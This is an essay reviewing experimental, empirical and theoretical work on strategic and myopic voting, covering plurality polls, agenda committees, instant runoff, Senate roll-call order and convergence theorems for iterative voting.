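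Students' expectations about each other could explain both the early agreements and the refusals. A student who feared that someone else would hold out might compromise early, while one who expected the others to give way might hold out. Bannikova and colleagues suggest that students may have settled early because they worried about failing to agree. They also point out that a single student could exploit the bots. Since bots always gave way before time ran out, a student who refused to move could get a result she preferred.

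These explanations remain guesses. Students may have found it easier to join whoever was leading, or may have held on to their favourites out of loyalty. The study compares how often and how quickly groups agreed, rather than whether each vote matched the model's prediction. Real voters differed from the model's myopic voters on both measures, so the study offers little evidence that the assumption of myopia fits human behaviour well. The result does support the paper's suggestion that people might benefit from letting software vote for them.

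### Strategic voting in mass elections

Voting strategically often means voting for one's favourite anyway, so counting only the voters who abandon their favourites misses most of those who would have done so if it had seemed useful.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voters from the subset who cast misaligned votes, meaning votes for someone other than their favourite. They fitted a model to Japanese general-election results and estimated that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic. Only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters, or about 1 to 4 per cent of all voters, cast misaligned votes. Kawai and Watanabe point out that earlier studies had measured misaligned voting and called it strategic voting.

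Both estimates are ranges because the model allows more than one outcome for the same election. They also depend on the details of the analysis. For example, a 2010 draft by Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 75.3 to 80.3 per cent of voters were strategic and that 2.4 to 5.5 per cent cast misaligned votes.

The small share of misaligned votes is consistent with the laboratory results. Tal and colleagues measured how often people compromised when their favourite was last in the poll, whereas Kawai and Watanabe's figure covers all strategic voters, most of whom may have had no reason to compromise. If 5 per cent of an electorate preferred a candidate with no chance and two-thirds of them compromised, about 3 per cent of all votes would be misaligned.

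The large share of strategic voters isn't evidence of myopic best responses either. As Xie's slides on *Inferring Strategic Voting* summarise the definition, a strategic voter considers the situations in which her vote would be decisive. A myopic voter who took a poll of a large electorate as exact would nearly always conclude that her vote could not matter, and would vote sincerely. To judge when her vote might be decisive, a voter needs some belief about how others will vote. She would count as strategic whether she relied on the latest poll or thought about how other people would respond to it.

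Studies that look for visible strategic voting find less of it. Fairstein and colleagues cite Abramson and others, whose results from the 1988 United States presidential primaries were consistent with the calculus of voting. But only about 13 per cent of voters were obviously strategic, slightly more than the share who seemed to vote at random.

慶 (2024) compared strategic voters in Japan's 2017 general election and South Korea's 2016 National Assembly election. Strategic voting was more common in Japan, where strategic votes went in no consistent direction. In South Korea, strategic voters tended to choose the major parties, as expected if they were abandoning candidates with little chance of winning. Voters in both countries wanted to use their vote effectively, but they also wanted it to reflect their political views. A model based only on the current tally and a ranking of the candidates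 leaves out that second motive.

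## Votes that require looking further ahead

Votes held in stages test foresight better than polls in which a computer casts the other votes, because a voter who looks ahead to the next stage will sometimes vote against the option she prefers at the current one.

Legislatures often vote on an amendment first and then choose between the surviving version of the bill and the status quo. Suppose a committee of three does the same. The proposal is to hire a part-time assistant, and the amendment would make the post full-time. The members rank the three possible results as follows:

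| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Full-time | Part-time | Nobody |
| Evan | Part-time | Nobody | Full-time |
| Faye | Nobody | Full-time | Part-time |

A member who considers only the current vote supports whichever version she likes better. Dina and Faye vote for the full-time post, so the amendment passes two to one. Evan and Faye then vote to hire nobody, and Dina gets the result she likes least.

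Backward induction starts from the last vote, when only two options are left and everyone does best by voting sincerely. A full-time post would lose to hiring nobody, while a part-time post would win with the votes of Dina and Evan. The vote on the amendment is therefore a choice between hiring nobody and hiring a part-timer. Dina should vote against the amendment, even though she likes what it proposes, and the committee then hires a part-timer.

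Dina's better vote takes little reasoning about other people's reasoning. She only has to predict that her colleagues will vote sincerely at the end, which is one step of reasoning if level-0 voters are sincere. The hard part is thinking about the second vote during the first. Games in which everyone chooses once, such as Nagel's, don't measure this, so a person could do well in them and still vote as Dina did. In a longer agenda she would need both to look ahead and to reason about her colleagues' reasoning, because they might be looking ahead at the middle stages too.

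### Committees that follow an agenda

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) used laboratory committees to test whether an agenda could have produced a real club's decision. They concluded that the decision was not an accident. In their model, members follow different decision rules with different probabilities. According to a later review in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010), myopic rules described the votes accurately when a committee met only once.

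In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) had committees meet repeatedly. People voted myopically at first and more strategically with experience, though less strategically than Eckel and Holt had expected. Holding several meetings with the same preferences did more to encourage strategic voting than announcing how many members had each set of preferences.

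That comparison suggests that people learned by trial and error. The announcement gave members the information they needed for backward induction, so it should have helped a lot if they could look ahead and lacked only that information. Repeated meetings let them learn from results. After watching the amendment pass and the proposal fail a few times, Dina might try voting the other way without working out why it helps.

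Whoever sets the agenda can benefit from knowing whether voters look ahead. If Faye knows that Dina votes myopically, she can defeat the proposal by introducing the amendment herself, but this won't work if Dina looks ahead.

Herzberg and Wilson (1988) varied the length of the agenda in an experiment, and expected strategic voting to become rarer as the agenda grew. Van der Straeten and colleagues report that strategic voting was uncommon throughout and most frequent at intermediate lengths. The other voters were computers whose votes the participants knew in advance, so doubts about other people's intelligence can't explain why so many participants voted sincerely.

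### Where the calculation is easy and where it is hard

Van der Straeten and colleagues ran experimental elections with 734 people in Paris, Lille and Montreal, in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at points 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each voter also had a position on the line. She earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between her position and the winner's. Each group held four successive elections under the same voting rule, with the results announced after each. One election chosen at random determined everyone's pay.

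All the groups used both plurality and a two-round system, in which the top two candidates meet in a runoff. The researchers compared four accounts of how people vote. A sincere voter chooses the nearest candidate. A strategic voter maximises her expected payoff, given roughly correct beliefs about the other votes. The other two accounts are rules of thumb, in which the voter chooses the nearest of the top two candidates or the nearest of the top three. The table shows the percentage of votes that each account predicted correctly, among those for which it made a single prediction.

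| | Plurality, first election | Plurality, fourth election | Two rounds, first election | Two rounds, fourth election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 69 | 45 | 74 | 55 |
| Strategic | 54 | 87 | 54 | 63 |
| Nearest of the top two | 50 | 80 | 43 | 67 |
| Nearest of the top three | 68 | 67 | 64 | 76 |

By the fourth plurality election, the strategic account was clearly the best, but the myopic model did equally well. When Van der Straeten and colleagues assumed that each voter expected the others to repeat their previous votes exactly, they predicted 79 per cent of the testable votes in the last three plurality elections, compared with 78 per cent when they assumed correct expectations. Votes had settled on two candidates, so the last result was a good forecast of the next one, and assuming that voters looked further ahead did not improve the predictions.

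In the two-round elections, the rule of thumb based on the top three did better than the strategic account. The strategic account went wrong mainly with moderate voters. Take a voter at position 7 who knows that only the candidates at 6, 10 and 14 have a chance of reaching the runoff. She would earn 19 if the nearest candidate won, 17 if the centrist did and 13 if the candidate at 14 did. The centrist would beat either rival in a runoff. If he is eliminated, the other two have an even chance and her expected payoff is

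(19 + 13) / 2 = 16.

She should therefore help the centrist into the runoff, even though she prefers another candidate who is doing well. Like Dina, she only has to predict that people will vote sincerely in the final vote, and 94 per cent of actual runoff votes were for the better-paying candidate. Yet when moderates' sincere and strategic votes differed in this way, only 17 of 91 votes were strategic. Voters near the ends of the line, who mostly just had to give up a hopeless candidate, voted strategically in 32 of the 43 cases where the two votes differed.

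The moderates had little to gain from the better vote, which was worth at most about one euro, and only if it decided who reached the runoff. But the extremists' votes were also unlikely to decide anything, and most extremists still switched. People readily gave up losing candidates but seldom abandoned a strong one to improve the result of a later round.

Some groups also tried approval voting. The strategic rule is to approve everyone you prefer to the likely winner, and to approve the likely winner only if you prefer him to the runner-up. This rule correctly predicted 87 per cent of decisions about individual candidates. The figure was the same in the first election, before anyone had seen a result, so people may just have approved the candidates near them.

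Other groups ranked all five candidates. Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people voted sincerely under this rule because the strategic calculation was too difficult. But they did not work out what the strategic ballots would have been, so they could not test whether strategic or sincere voting better explained the results. Their measure of sincerity is also generous, because it counts pairs of candidates rather than whole ballots. Voters put 91 per cent of pairs in the sincere order, but ranking five candidates involves ten pairs, so an average of about one pair per ballot was reversed.

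### A rule of thumb in ranked voting

The ranked rule in that experiment is often called instant runoff. If no candidate is the first choice of a majority, the one with the fewest first choices drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Campaigners argue that people will rank candidates honestly under this rule because they can't work out a better strategy.

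In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this with 104 people in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant saw the ballots of three computer voters before voting, so they had no human reactions to predict. Participants had to pass a test on the rules. They voted under both instant runoff and the Borda count, with the same six sets of computer ballots under each.

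Suppose a participant ranks Ames first, Burke second and Cole third, and earns $40 if Ames wins, $30 if Burke wins and $20 if Cole wins. In two of these sets, one computer puts Burke first and two put Cole first. The computer that puts Burke first has Cole as its second choice in one set and Ames in the other.

If the participant ranks the candidates sincerely, Ames and Burke each have one first choice, and a random draw eliminates one of them. If the draw eliminates Burke, his supporter's ballot passes to Cole in the first set, and Cole wins. In the second set it passes to Ames, who then ties with Cole. The participant can therefore expect to earn $22.50 from a sincere ballot in the first set and $27.50 in the second. If she moves Burke above Ames, she can expect $25 in both sets, because Ames is eliminated and Burke ties with Cole. She should therefore move Burke up in the first set and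 rank sincerely in the second.

The same ballots are best under the Borda count. The table shows how participants voted on their first attempt.

| | Moving Burke up pays more | Sincere ranking pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff: moved Burke up | 39% | 36% |
| Instant runoff: sincere | 18% | 22% |
| Borda count: moved Burke up | 52% | 10% |
| Borda count: sincere | 6% | 55% |

Participants voted quite differently in the two cases under the Borda count, but barely distinguished between them under instant runoff. To see the difference under instant runoff, they had to imagine Burke being eliminated and his supporter's ballot going to the next candidate.

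Unequal stakes weaken the contrast a little. Choosing the worse of these two ballots cost an expected $2.50 under instant runoff but $5 or $10 under Borda, and only one of the 24 elections counted for pay.

Across all six sets, 35 per cent of ballots under instant runoff were optimal, compared with 49 per cent under Borda. Under instant runoff, participants cast the same ballots almost as often when those ballots were not optimal, 34 per cent of the time, so there is hardly any sign that they chose them strategically. Under Borda, they cast the same ballots only 20 per cent of the time when those were not optimal.

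Despite this difficulty, only 20 per cent of instant-runoff ballots were sincere. In 38.5 per cent, voters swapped their top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call lifting. They point out that lifting resembles giving up a trailing favourite under plurality. In the two cases above, it is exactly the myopic best response to the first choices under plurality, because a vote for Burke would bring him level with Cole. Many participants may have responded to the tally of first choices and ignored the later rounds of counting.

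Lifting may also explain the reversed pairs in Van der Straeten and colleagues' ranked ballots, since swapping the top two candidates reverses exactly one pair.

Participants cast a second ballot after seeing the result of the first. Those whose first ballot was optimal cast another optimal ballot 92 per cent of the time under Borda, against 61 per cent under instant runoff. Experience raised earnings under Borda but not under instant runoff. A random draw also decided elections more often under instant runoff, so participants could easily cast a good ballot and still get a bad result.

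### Voting on rules that change behaviour

People sometimes vote on the rules under which they will later deal with each other. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) studies whether voters foresee how others will adapt to such rules. Students first played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. They then voted on whether to impose a tax of one point on cooperating and four points on defecting. The table shows what a player earns.

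| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| No tax: cooperate | 9 | 3 |
| No tax: defect | 11 | 5 |
| Tax: cooperate | 8 | 2 |
| Tax: defect | 7 | 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff, so a voter who expects everyone to keep behaving as before will oppose it. But it also makes cooperating the better action whatever the other player does. If everyone adapts, each player earns 8 with the tax, compared with 5 without it.

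In groups that were randomly assigned a game, 92 per cent of choices were cooperative in the game with the tax, compared with 16 per cent in the game without it. Even so, 54 per cent of the 528 students who voted chose the game without the tax.

A student who always picks the better action for herself can expect 5 + 6β points without the tax and 2 + 6β′ with it, where β and β′ are the chances that the other player cooperates in each case. She should support the tax if

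β′ − β > 1/2.

The true difference was 76 percentage points. Students who began without the tax expected a difference of only 35 points on average, and those who expected the least change were the most likely to vote against the tax.

Attachment to the familiar doesn't fully explain the preference for the untaxed game. Other groups began with the tax and voted on whether to remove it, and half of them chose to. Students' doubts that their vote would affect the outcome don't explain the result either. In some sessions one randomly chosen student decided for the group, so each had a one-in-six chance of making the decision, and 53 per cent still chose the worse game.

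To check that beliefs were driving the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a second experiment with 192 students. They fixed each student's actions and had her play against a computer that copied earlier players. Half the students saw results from earlier groups in which 50 per cent had cooperated both with and without the tax. The other half saw results from groups in which 17 per cent had cooperated without the tax and 83 per cent with it. Among students who saw equal cooperation rates, 76 per cent voted against the tax, compared with just under 42 per cent of those who saw more cooperation with the tax.

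On average, these students expected about half of the real change, so they were not fully myopic. Level-k models don't fit them well either. In those models, a level-1 student thinks others choose at random in both games and therefore votes against the tax, while anyone at a higher level votes for it. But the students who voted against it expected cooperation to rise, by about 20 points on average. The students also played Nagel's guessing game at the end, and the numbers they chose did not predict their votes.

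When groups voted before every round, opposition to the tax fell with experience, from 51 to 28 per cent over five votes. Most of the remaining opponents had already played the taxed game, and most of those had seen enough extra cooperation to justify supporting the tax.

### Senators who vote in turn

The strongest evidence that voters look ahead comes from the United States Senate, where a clerk calls the roll in alphabetical order. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators break with their party more often when they are called earlier.

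An earlier version of the study, *Backward Induction in the Wild* (Spenkuch 2014), explains why a farsighted senator would behave this way. Suppose a party needs two more votes to pass a bill and three of its senators have yet to vote. Each would lose one unit by voting for the bill, perhaps because it is unpopular at home, but would gain two if it passed. The last senator will vote yes if her vote is needed, because she would gain one unit overall instead of getting nothing. The second will also vote yes if the first has voted no, since otherwise the bill fails. The first senator can work this out, vote no and still see the bill pass. A myopic senator would not notice the advantage of going first, so her place in the alphabet should make no difference to her vote.

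Senators whose names begin with A may differ from those whose names begin with W in all sorts of ways. Spenkuch therefore compared each senator with himself or herself. A senator's place in the order changes when colleagues retire, die, lose their seats or miss a vote. Spenkuch estimated the equation

d = μ + λo + ε,

where d is 1 if the senator votes against most of the party and 0 otherwise, μ is that senator's usual tendency to do so, o is the senator's place in the order from 0 (first) to 1 (last), and ε covers everything else. Myopic voting implies that λ is zero. In about three million votes from 1857 to 2013, λ was negative and statistically significant, although the size of the effect was uncertain.

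The pattern also varied as the theory predicts. It was strong in close votes and absent in lopsided ones, where no single defection would change the result. It was also absent in the House of Representatives, which has voted electronically, in no fixed order, since the 1970s. The 2018 article considers whether senators were instead learning from earlier votes or selling their own votes, and rejects both explanations.

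Spenkuch's senators seemed to allow for colleagues who voted soon after them, but not for those more than fifteen places later. They also misjudged some votes, defecting on bills that then narrowly failed. A senator can follow the optimal strategy without solving the whole game, by voting their own way if enough later colleagues will support the party. But this still requires predicting what others will do after the senator's own vote, which a myopic voter never does.

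There are reasons to doubt the finding. The records show how senators voted but not when, and many arrive after the clerk has called their names. Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, looked for the same pattern in the 113th to 117th Congresses, in the House and in three state legislatures, and did not find it. The House result is expected if the explanation depends on a fixed voting order, and five Congresses may be too few to reveal a small effect. Zelizer's other Senate test is harder to dismiss because it had more statistical power and also found no effect. Zelizer's replication raised further questions about the original analysis, and a new data set on prominent bills contained no case of a pivotal senator voting against constituents' wishes.

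The Senate evidence is therefore a good reason not to assume that all voters are myopic, but it is too contested to show that experienced legislators generally look ahead.

### Experience, stakes or selection

If the Senate finding is right, senators looked ahead when students often did not, perhaps because senators have far more at stake. Alaoui and Penta's experiments suggest that people reason further when more depends on it. Senators may also be unusually good at strategy, since they have won elections.

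Neither explanation fits the behaviour of new senators, though. Spenkuch found no sign of looking ahead in senators' first several hundred votes, and could reject myopia only for those who had cast more than a thousand. Senators take around four years to cast that many, at an average of about 512 roll calls per two-year Congress. A new senator faces the same stakes as a long-serving one and has already won an election, so experience looks like the better explanation.

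Selection could still play a part later on, since strategic skill may have helped some senators stay in office long enough to reach a thousand votes. Any effect among new senators would also be harder to detect with fewer votes. Following the same senators from their first vote to their thousandth would separate learning from selection.

The laboratory results also suggest that some kinds of experience help voters look ahead. Eckel and Holt's committees improved when they faced the same situation again, and most of the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment came to support the tax once they could try it. Repetition did not help under instant runoff, where the connection between a ballot and its result was harder to see. Senators get unusually good practice because they face the same colleagues hundreds of times a year, know most of their views, and learn within minutes whether the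 party needed their vote. A hiring committee that meets once to fill one post gets no such practice.

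## What the myopic assumption predicts in voting models

If practice teaches voters to look ahead, a model of myopic voters will be wrong about some committees. How much that matters depends on whether deeper reasoning would change the model's predictions.

### When the voting must stop

In 2010, Meir and colleagues proved that a plurality vote with myopic voters always ends in a Nash equilibrium under four conditions:

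- Every vote counts equally.
- Voters change their ballots one at a time, in any order.
- A fixed order of candidates, such as the alphabet, settles ties.
- A voter who changes her ballot votes for the best winner she can get, and that candidate then wins.

The voters can start from any ballots, sincere or not, and some may never change theirs. In 2016, Meir and colleagues relaxed the last condition to allow any change of ballot that gives the voter a better result, as long as they vote for the new winner.

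The proof shows that voters run out of moves. Suppose a voter leaves Burke, who is losing, for Ames, who then wins. Let s be the winner's vote total before she moves. Afterwards the old winner still has s votes, Ames has at least s, and Burke has at most s − 1. If any voter then switched to Burke, he would have at most s votes, and at least one rival would still beat him, on the tie-break if necessary. Later moves don't help him, because each one takes a vote from only one candidate and produces a winner with at least s votes.

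So nobody has a myopic reason to vote for Burke again, and he can only lose votes. With n voters and m candidates, there can be at most nm moves away from losing candidates. In every other move, a voter switches from the current winner to a new winner she likes better, and she can do this at most m − 1 times in a row before she runs out of better candidates. The total is at most m²n² moves.

If everyone starts by voting sincerely, the second kind of move never happens. Each change takes a voter further down her ranking, so with m candidates she can make at most m − 1 changes. For seven voters and three candidates, the limit is 14 moves in total, although the hiring committee stops after one.

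Assuming that voters are myopic also narrows down who can win, much more than Nash equilibrium does. Kavner and Xia show in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) that a candidate can win in the end only if, at the start, he was already winning or needed just one more vote to win. The order in which voters move then works like a tie-break among these candidates.

The conditions matter, though. Take a committee of three in which one member always votes for Ames. Beth ranks Ames first, then Burke, then Cole, and Carl ranks them in the opposite order. Beth starts by voting for Burke and Carl for Cole, so all three candidates are tied and Ames wins alphabetically. Carl switches to Burke, who wins. Beth then switches from Burke to Cole, which restores the three-way tie and elects Ames. Carl also switches to Cole, who wins, so Beth goes back to Burke, and the votes are the same as at the start. Every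 move gives the mover the best available winner, but the process never ends. It would have stopped if Beth had switched to Ames instead.

Voters with unequal numbers of votes can also keep changing their ballots forever, even if they all start sincerely and always switch to the candidate who becomes the new winner. Meir and colleagues give an example in which three voters have one, two and three votes, so the theorem would not cover a shareholder meeting. If a random draw settles ties, voters are certain to stop changing their ballots when they start sincerely and always choose their best reply. From other starting ballots they can go on forever, although some sequence of moves always leads to an equilibrium.

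Few other voting rules have a similar guarantee. The table summarises the results Meir and colleagues collected for voters who move one at a time and choose their best reply, with ties broken in a fixed order.

| Rule | Does the process always stop? |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes, if voters name the new winner |
| Veto (each voter rejects one candidate, and the fewest rejections wins) | Yes, with a similar restriction |
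| Approval voting | No, but restricting which replies voters may choose prevents cycles |
| Each voter names a fixed number of candidates, two or more | No |
| Borda count | No |
| Instant runoff, and several rules based on head-to-head comparisons | No, even from sincere ballots |

In simulations, however, voting nearly always settles, even under rules that allow cycles. Meir and colleagues think this is because cycles usually have a way out, which voters are likely to find when they move in an irregular order. Some cycles under the Borda count have no way out, but the known examples involve only two voters.

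### The poll of 45, 40 and 15

In larger groups, the process usually stops before anyone moves. With 45 votes for a, 40 for b and 15 for c, a stays in the lead under exact myopic best responses, even if all of c's supporters prefer b to a.

Meir and colleagues proposed local dominance in 2014 to fix this. Under local dominance, a voter allows for error in the tally and switches only if switching might help and could not hurt. One measure of the error is r, the total number of votes that might need to be added or removed to correct the tally. When r is 0, the voter makes an ordinary myopic best response.

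Suppose a supporter of c prefers b to a, and a wins ties. If r is 4, she can't elect b in any case she considers, so she stays with c. If r is 5, b might really have 45 votes, and her vote would then elect b, so she switches. She also switches for every larger value up to 30. From 31 on, c might have enough votes to win with her help, so she stays with c because leaving could hurt her. A voter therefore votes sincerely if she trusts the poll completely or hardly at all.

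If all 15 of c's supporters prefer b to a and have r = 5, they switch to b one at a time until b has 51 votes, a has 45 and c has 4. The remaining four don't switch because b now leads by six, and they no longer think their votes could matter. So allowing for a small error in the poll changes the winner from a to b, although the voters are as myopic as before.

Meir and colleagues proved that this process also stops within n(m − 1) moves if voters all have the same r, start by voting sincerely and move one at a time. The reasons are similar, in that voters always move to a candidate they like less, and candidates drop out of contention and never return.

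They also simulated elections with 108 combinations of group size, number of candidates and pattern of preferences. Strategic voting rose and then fell as r increased. At its peak, over 75 per cent of voters ended up supporting one of two candidates, which matches Duverger's law that plurality voting tends to concentrate support on two contenders. When simulations began from random ballots, the same candidate usually won, from around 75 to 85 per cent of starting points near the peak. When voters had different values of r, the voting still settled, and minor candidates kept a few votes, as in real elections.

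These simulations are encouraging, but they test only whether the model produces familiar vote totals. The model's original version predicted individual ballots poorly in Fairstein and colleagues' comparison.

### Whether myopic voting makes the group better off

Brânzei and colleagues asked in 2013 how much harm myopic voters could do if they started from sincere ballots and changed their votes in the worst possible order. They scored each winner by the points it would get under the voting rule if everyone voted sincerely. Under plurality, the final winner has at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the sincere winner. The possible harm is greater under veto and greater still under Borda.

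The plurality result follows because a myopic voter switches only when that one switch would improve the outcome. As *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* points out, a candidate who starts two or more votes behind the winner never gains a vote. This is no longer guaranteed once voters allow for errors in the tally. In the poll above, voters using local dominance elect b, who started with five fewer first choices than a.

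Counting only first choices also ignores how much people like their other options. Kavner and Xia gave second and lower choices a value too, and found that the worst-case loss then grows in proportion to the number of voters. A small version of their example has 14 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ames | Cole | Burke |
| 5 | Burke | Ames | Cole |
| 3 | Cole | Burke | Ames |
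| 1 | Cole | Ames | Burke |

Ames and Burke tie in the sincere vote, and Ames wins the tie-break. Cole's supporters then move to whichever of the two they prefer when that changes the winner, and Burke always wins eventually. If a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, this myopic voting lowers the group's total from 16 to 13. But it improves the result by the standard of a head-to-head majority, because eight of the 14 voters prefer Burke to Ames.

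Myopic voting does better on average. Kavner and Xia proved that it raises the group's expected total if every ranking is equally likely for each voter. When two candidates are nearly tied, supporters of the others decide between them, and the candidate more people prefer wins. With n voters, such near-ties occur with a probability of around 1/√n and produce a gain of around √n, so the average gain does not shrink as the electorate grows. Ties among three or more candidates can do harm, but they are too rare to cancel out the gain. The gain per voter is tiny in a large electorate, though.

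Real preferences are not spread evenly over all rankings. Kavner and Xia (2024) considered other patterns of preference in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* and concluded that the average effect on welfare can be a gain or a loss. They also describe the evidence from experiments with people as inconclusive. The welfare results therefore give little reason to encourage myopic voting or to worry about it.

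### When everyone revises at once

In a large election, everyone sees the same poll and can respond before the next one. Weigel and colleagues therefore have all voters revise their votes together rather than in turn, starting from sincere ballots. They build on *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, by Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues. Each voter believes that every other ballot has a tiny, independent chance of changing, and she chooses the ballot that is best as that chance shrinks towards zero.

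She therefore concentrates on the most likely ways her vote could matter. In the poll of 45, 40 and 15, a supporter of c could tie b with a by voting for b if two of a's voters also changed to b. For her vote to tie c for first place, 19 other ballots would have to change. When each change is very unlikely, two changes are far more likely than 19, so she considers only a and b and votes for the one she prefers.

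Weigel and colleagues prove that if the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, voting settles after one revision. Every voter chooses between the top two, as in a runoff, and nobody wants to change again. The margin is four because a voter leaves out her own ballot when she considers the others, which can reduce the lead she sees to three. With a lead of three, the few changes needed to tie the top two aren't enough to bring anyone else into contention.

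If all 15 of c's supporters prefer b to a, three models of myopic voters make different predictions from the same poll:

| Model | Final votes for a | Final votes for b | Final votes for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best response to the exact tally | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Local dominance, r = 5, one voter at a time | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| Small chance of change in every ballot, all voters at once | 45 | 55 | 0 |

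None of these voters considers how others will respond to her. Their beliefs about the accuracy of the tally determine the winner here, and experiments on depth of reasoning do not measure those beliefs.

With three candidates, the runner-up needs to lead the third by only two votes, or by one if the gap between the top two is even. In closer races, one revision may not be enough. Weigel and colleagues give an example with nine voters, which I have restated using the hiring committee's candidates. Ames has four votes, Burke three and Cole two. Burke's supporters like Ames almost as much as Burke, and Cole's supporters like Burke almost as much as Cole.

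After the first poll, Cole's supporters move to Burke. At the same time, Burke's original supporters think he is too weak and move to Ames, so the next poll shows seven votes for Ames and two for Burke. With Cole out of the race, Burke's original supporters return to him and he wins by five votes to four.

Some elections never settle. In one with six voters, Ames, Burke and Cole start with two votes each. Ames's and Burke's supporters all move to Cole as a compromise, while Cole's supporters leave for their second choices. Cole's supporters then return, which gives him all six votes. Once he looks safe, Ames's and Burke's supporters go back to their favourites, and the three-way tie reappears. In other cycles, the leader changes from one poll to the next. Cycles can get longer as the electorate grows. In an example with 27 voters, the poll repeats every five rounds and the individual ballots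 every ten.

*Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* proves that such cycles can persist even if only some voters respond to each poll, provided that share is large enough. Its main examples use approval voting, where a cycle can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last. These bad cycles were rare in simulations where voters followed one simple rule of thumb, but appeared in more than 15 per cent of some simulated electorates when voters refused to approve candidates they ranked low.

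Under plurality, the close races that cause trouble become rarer as the electorate grows. If each voter is equally likely to favour any of three candidates, the chance of failing to meet Weigel and colleagues' three-candidate condition is about 5 per cent with 1,000 voters and 0.5 per cent with 100,000, using a normal approximation. If two candidates are clearly more popular than the rest, the chance falls much faster. In a committee of seven where every candidate has some support, only splits of 3–3–1 and 4–2–1 meet the condition. The hiring committee splits 3–2–2, so it fails the condition, and its members would keep changing their votes indefinitely.

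### Where a second step of reasoning changes nothing

The theorem about the four-vote lead implies that, if level-0 voters are sincere, reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change anyone's ballot. The first revision gives the level-1 ballots, and a level-2 voter expects everyone else to cast those. Nobody wants to change after the first revision, so her best response is the ballot she would have cast at level 1. The same is true at every higher level.

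It also holds for a voter who thinks that some of the others will stay sincere and some will revise. Revisions only move votes from the lower candidates to the top two, so the runner-up's lead over the lower candidates can only grow. She still votes for whichever of the top two she prefers. Assuming myopia therefore leads to the same predicted ballots as assuming deeper reasoning in these elections. This inference requires everyone to see the same poll. In Myatt's model, where voters have different information, anticipating the others changes how people vote.

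In close races, the models make different predictions. In the nine-voter example, Burke's supporters leave him if they reason one step, but stay if they reason two, because they expect Cole's supporters to join them. In examples where the polls cycle, such as the hiring committee, the predicted votes also cycle as the level of reasoning rises. A modeller who replaces myopic voters with deeper thinkers in these cases still can't predict the vote without knowing how many steps they reason.

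### Models of farsighted voters

Some theorists have dropped the assumption of myopia from models of iterative voting. Polukarov (2014), in *STSM Report*, describes work with Omer Lev in which each voter has a "radius", the number of steps within which she expects her move to benefit her. *Nonmyopic voting dynamics*, by Lev, Obraztsova and co-authors, gives voters a similar horizon and makes them optimistic, in that a voter changes her ballot when she believes the result would improve if some others also changed theirs.

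In the poll of 45, 40 and 15, b needs six more votes to beat a. An optimist who is willing to count on five others to join her would switch from c to b. Local dominance predicts the same ballot for a voter with r = 5, so we can't tell from the switch whether a voter doubts the poll or hopes that others will follow her.

The two models can differ when a move might backfire. Suppose an Ames supporter on the hiring committee has moved to Burke, who now beats Cole on a tie-break. A voter following local dominance would not go back to Ames, because that could elect Cole. An optimist might go back, hoping that one of Burke's supporters would join her.

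A voter who tries to work out what others will do may switch less often than a myopic one. An Ames supporter who expects Burke's supporters to give in first will wait. Farsighted models can therefore predict more or less switching than the myopic model, depending on whether voters hope others will follow them or hope others will switch first.

Models in which voters look ahead can also predict worse results than myopic ones. Kavner and Xia cite a proof by Xia and Conitzer that when people vote once each in a fixed order and foresee everything that follows, the winner can be very unpopular. Myopic voters who start by voting sincerely and trust an exact tally can't move the result that far from the sincere one, at least as measured by first choices.

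*A Model of Farsighted Voting* (Penn, 2007) studies a setting in which a policy stays in force until new legislation replaces it. Voters care about both the policy they get today and the policies likely to replace it, so a voter might reject a proposal she likes because of what it would lead to. In iterative voting only the final result counts, so the two kinds of model are not direct alternatives.

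### Whether the assumption is just convenient

Theorists assume myopia partly because it lets them prove theorems. Meir and colleagues recommend best replies as a "baseline" for predicting human voters partly because the process is simple and needs little information, and partly because it converges. Convergence makes a model easier to use, but it isn't evidence that people vote that way.

Still, the theorems depend at least as much on other assumptions. Equally myopic voters may never settle if they all revise their votes at once, or if their votes carry different weights. Experiments on depth of reasoning cannot support the assumption that people take turns, so even perfect evidence of myopia would not be enough to apply the 2010 theorem to a real vote.

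The theorem is less sensitive to other departures from the model. It still holds when some people always vote for their favourite. It also limits the total number of moves, so the process must end even if voters sometimes pass up a good move, although it may end before reaching an equilibrium. This fits Tal and colleagues' observation that groups usually settled even though players often ignored a profitable change. Voters who choose at random are a bigger problem, because nothing limits how often they move.

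In a large election with a clear top two, assuming that voters are myopic does little harm, because a second step of reasoning leads to the same ballots. People vote in rounds most often in small committees, where near-ties are also most common. In models of these committees, assuming myopic rather than farsighted voters can change who wins, so a modeller needs evidence about how committee members behave.
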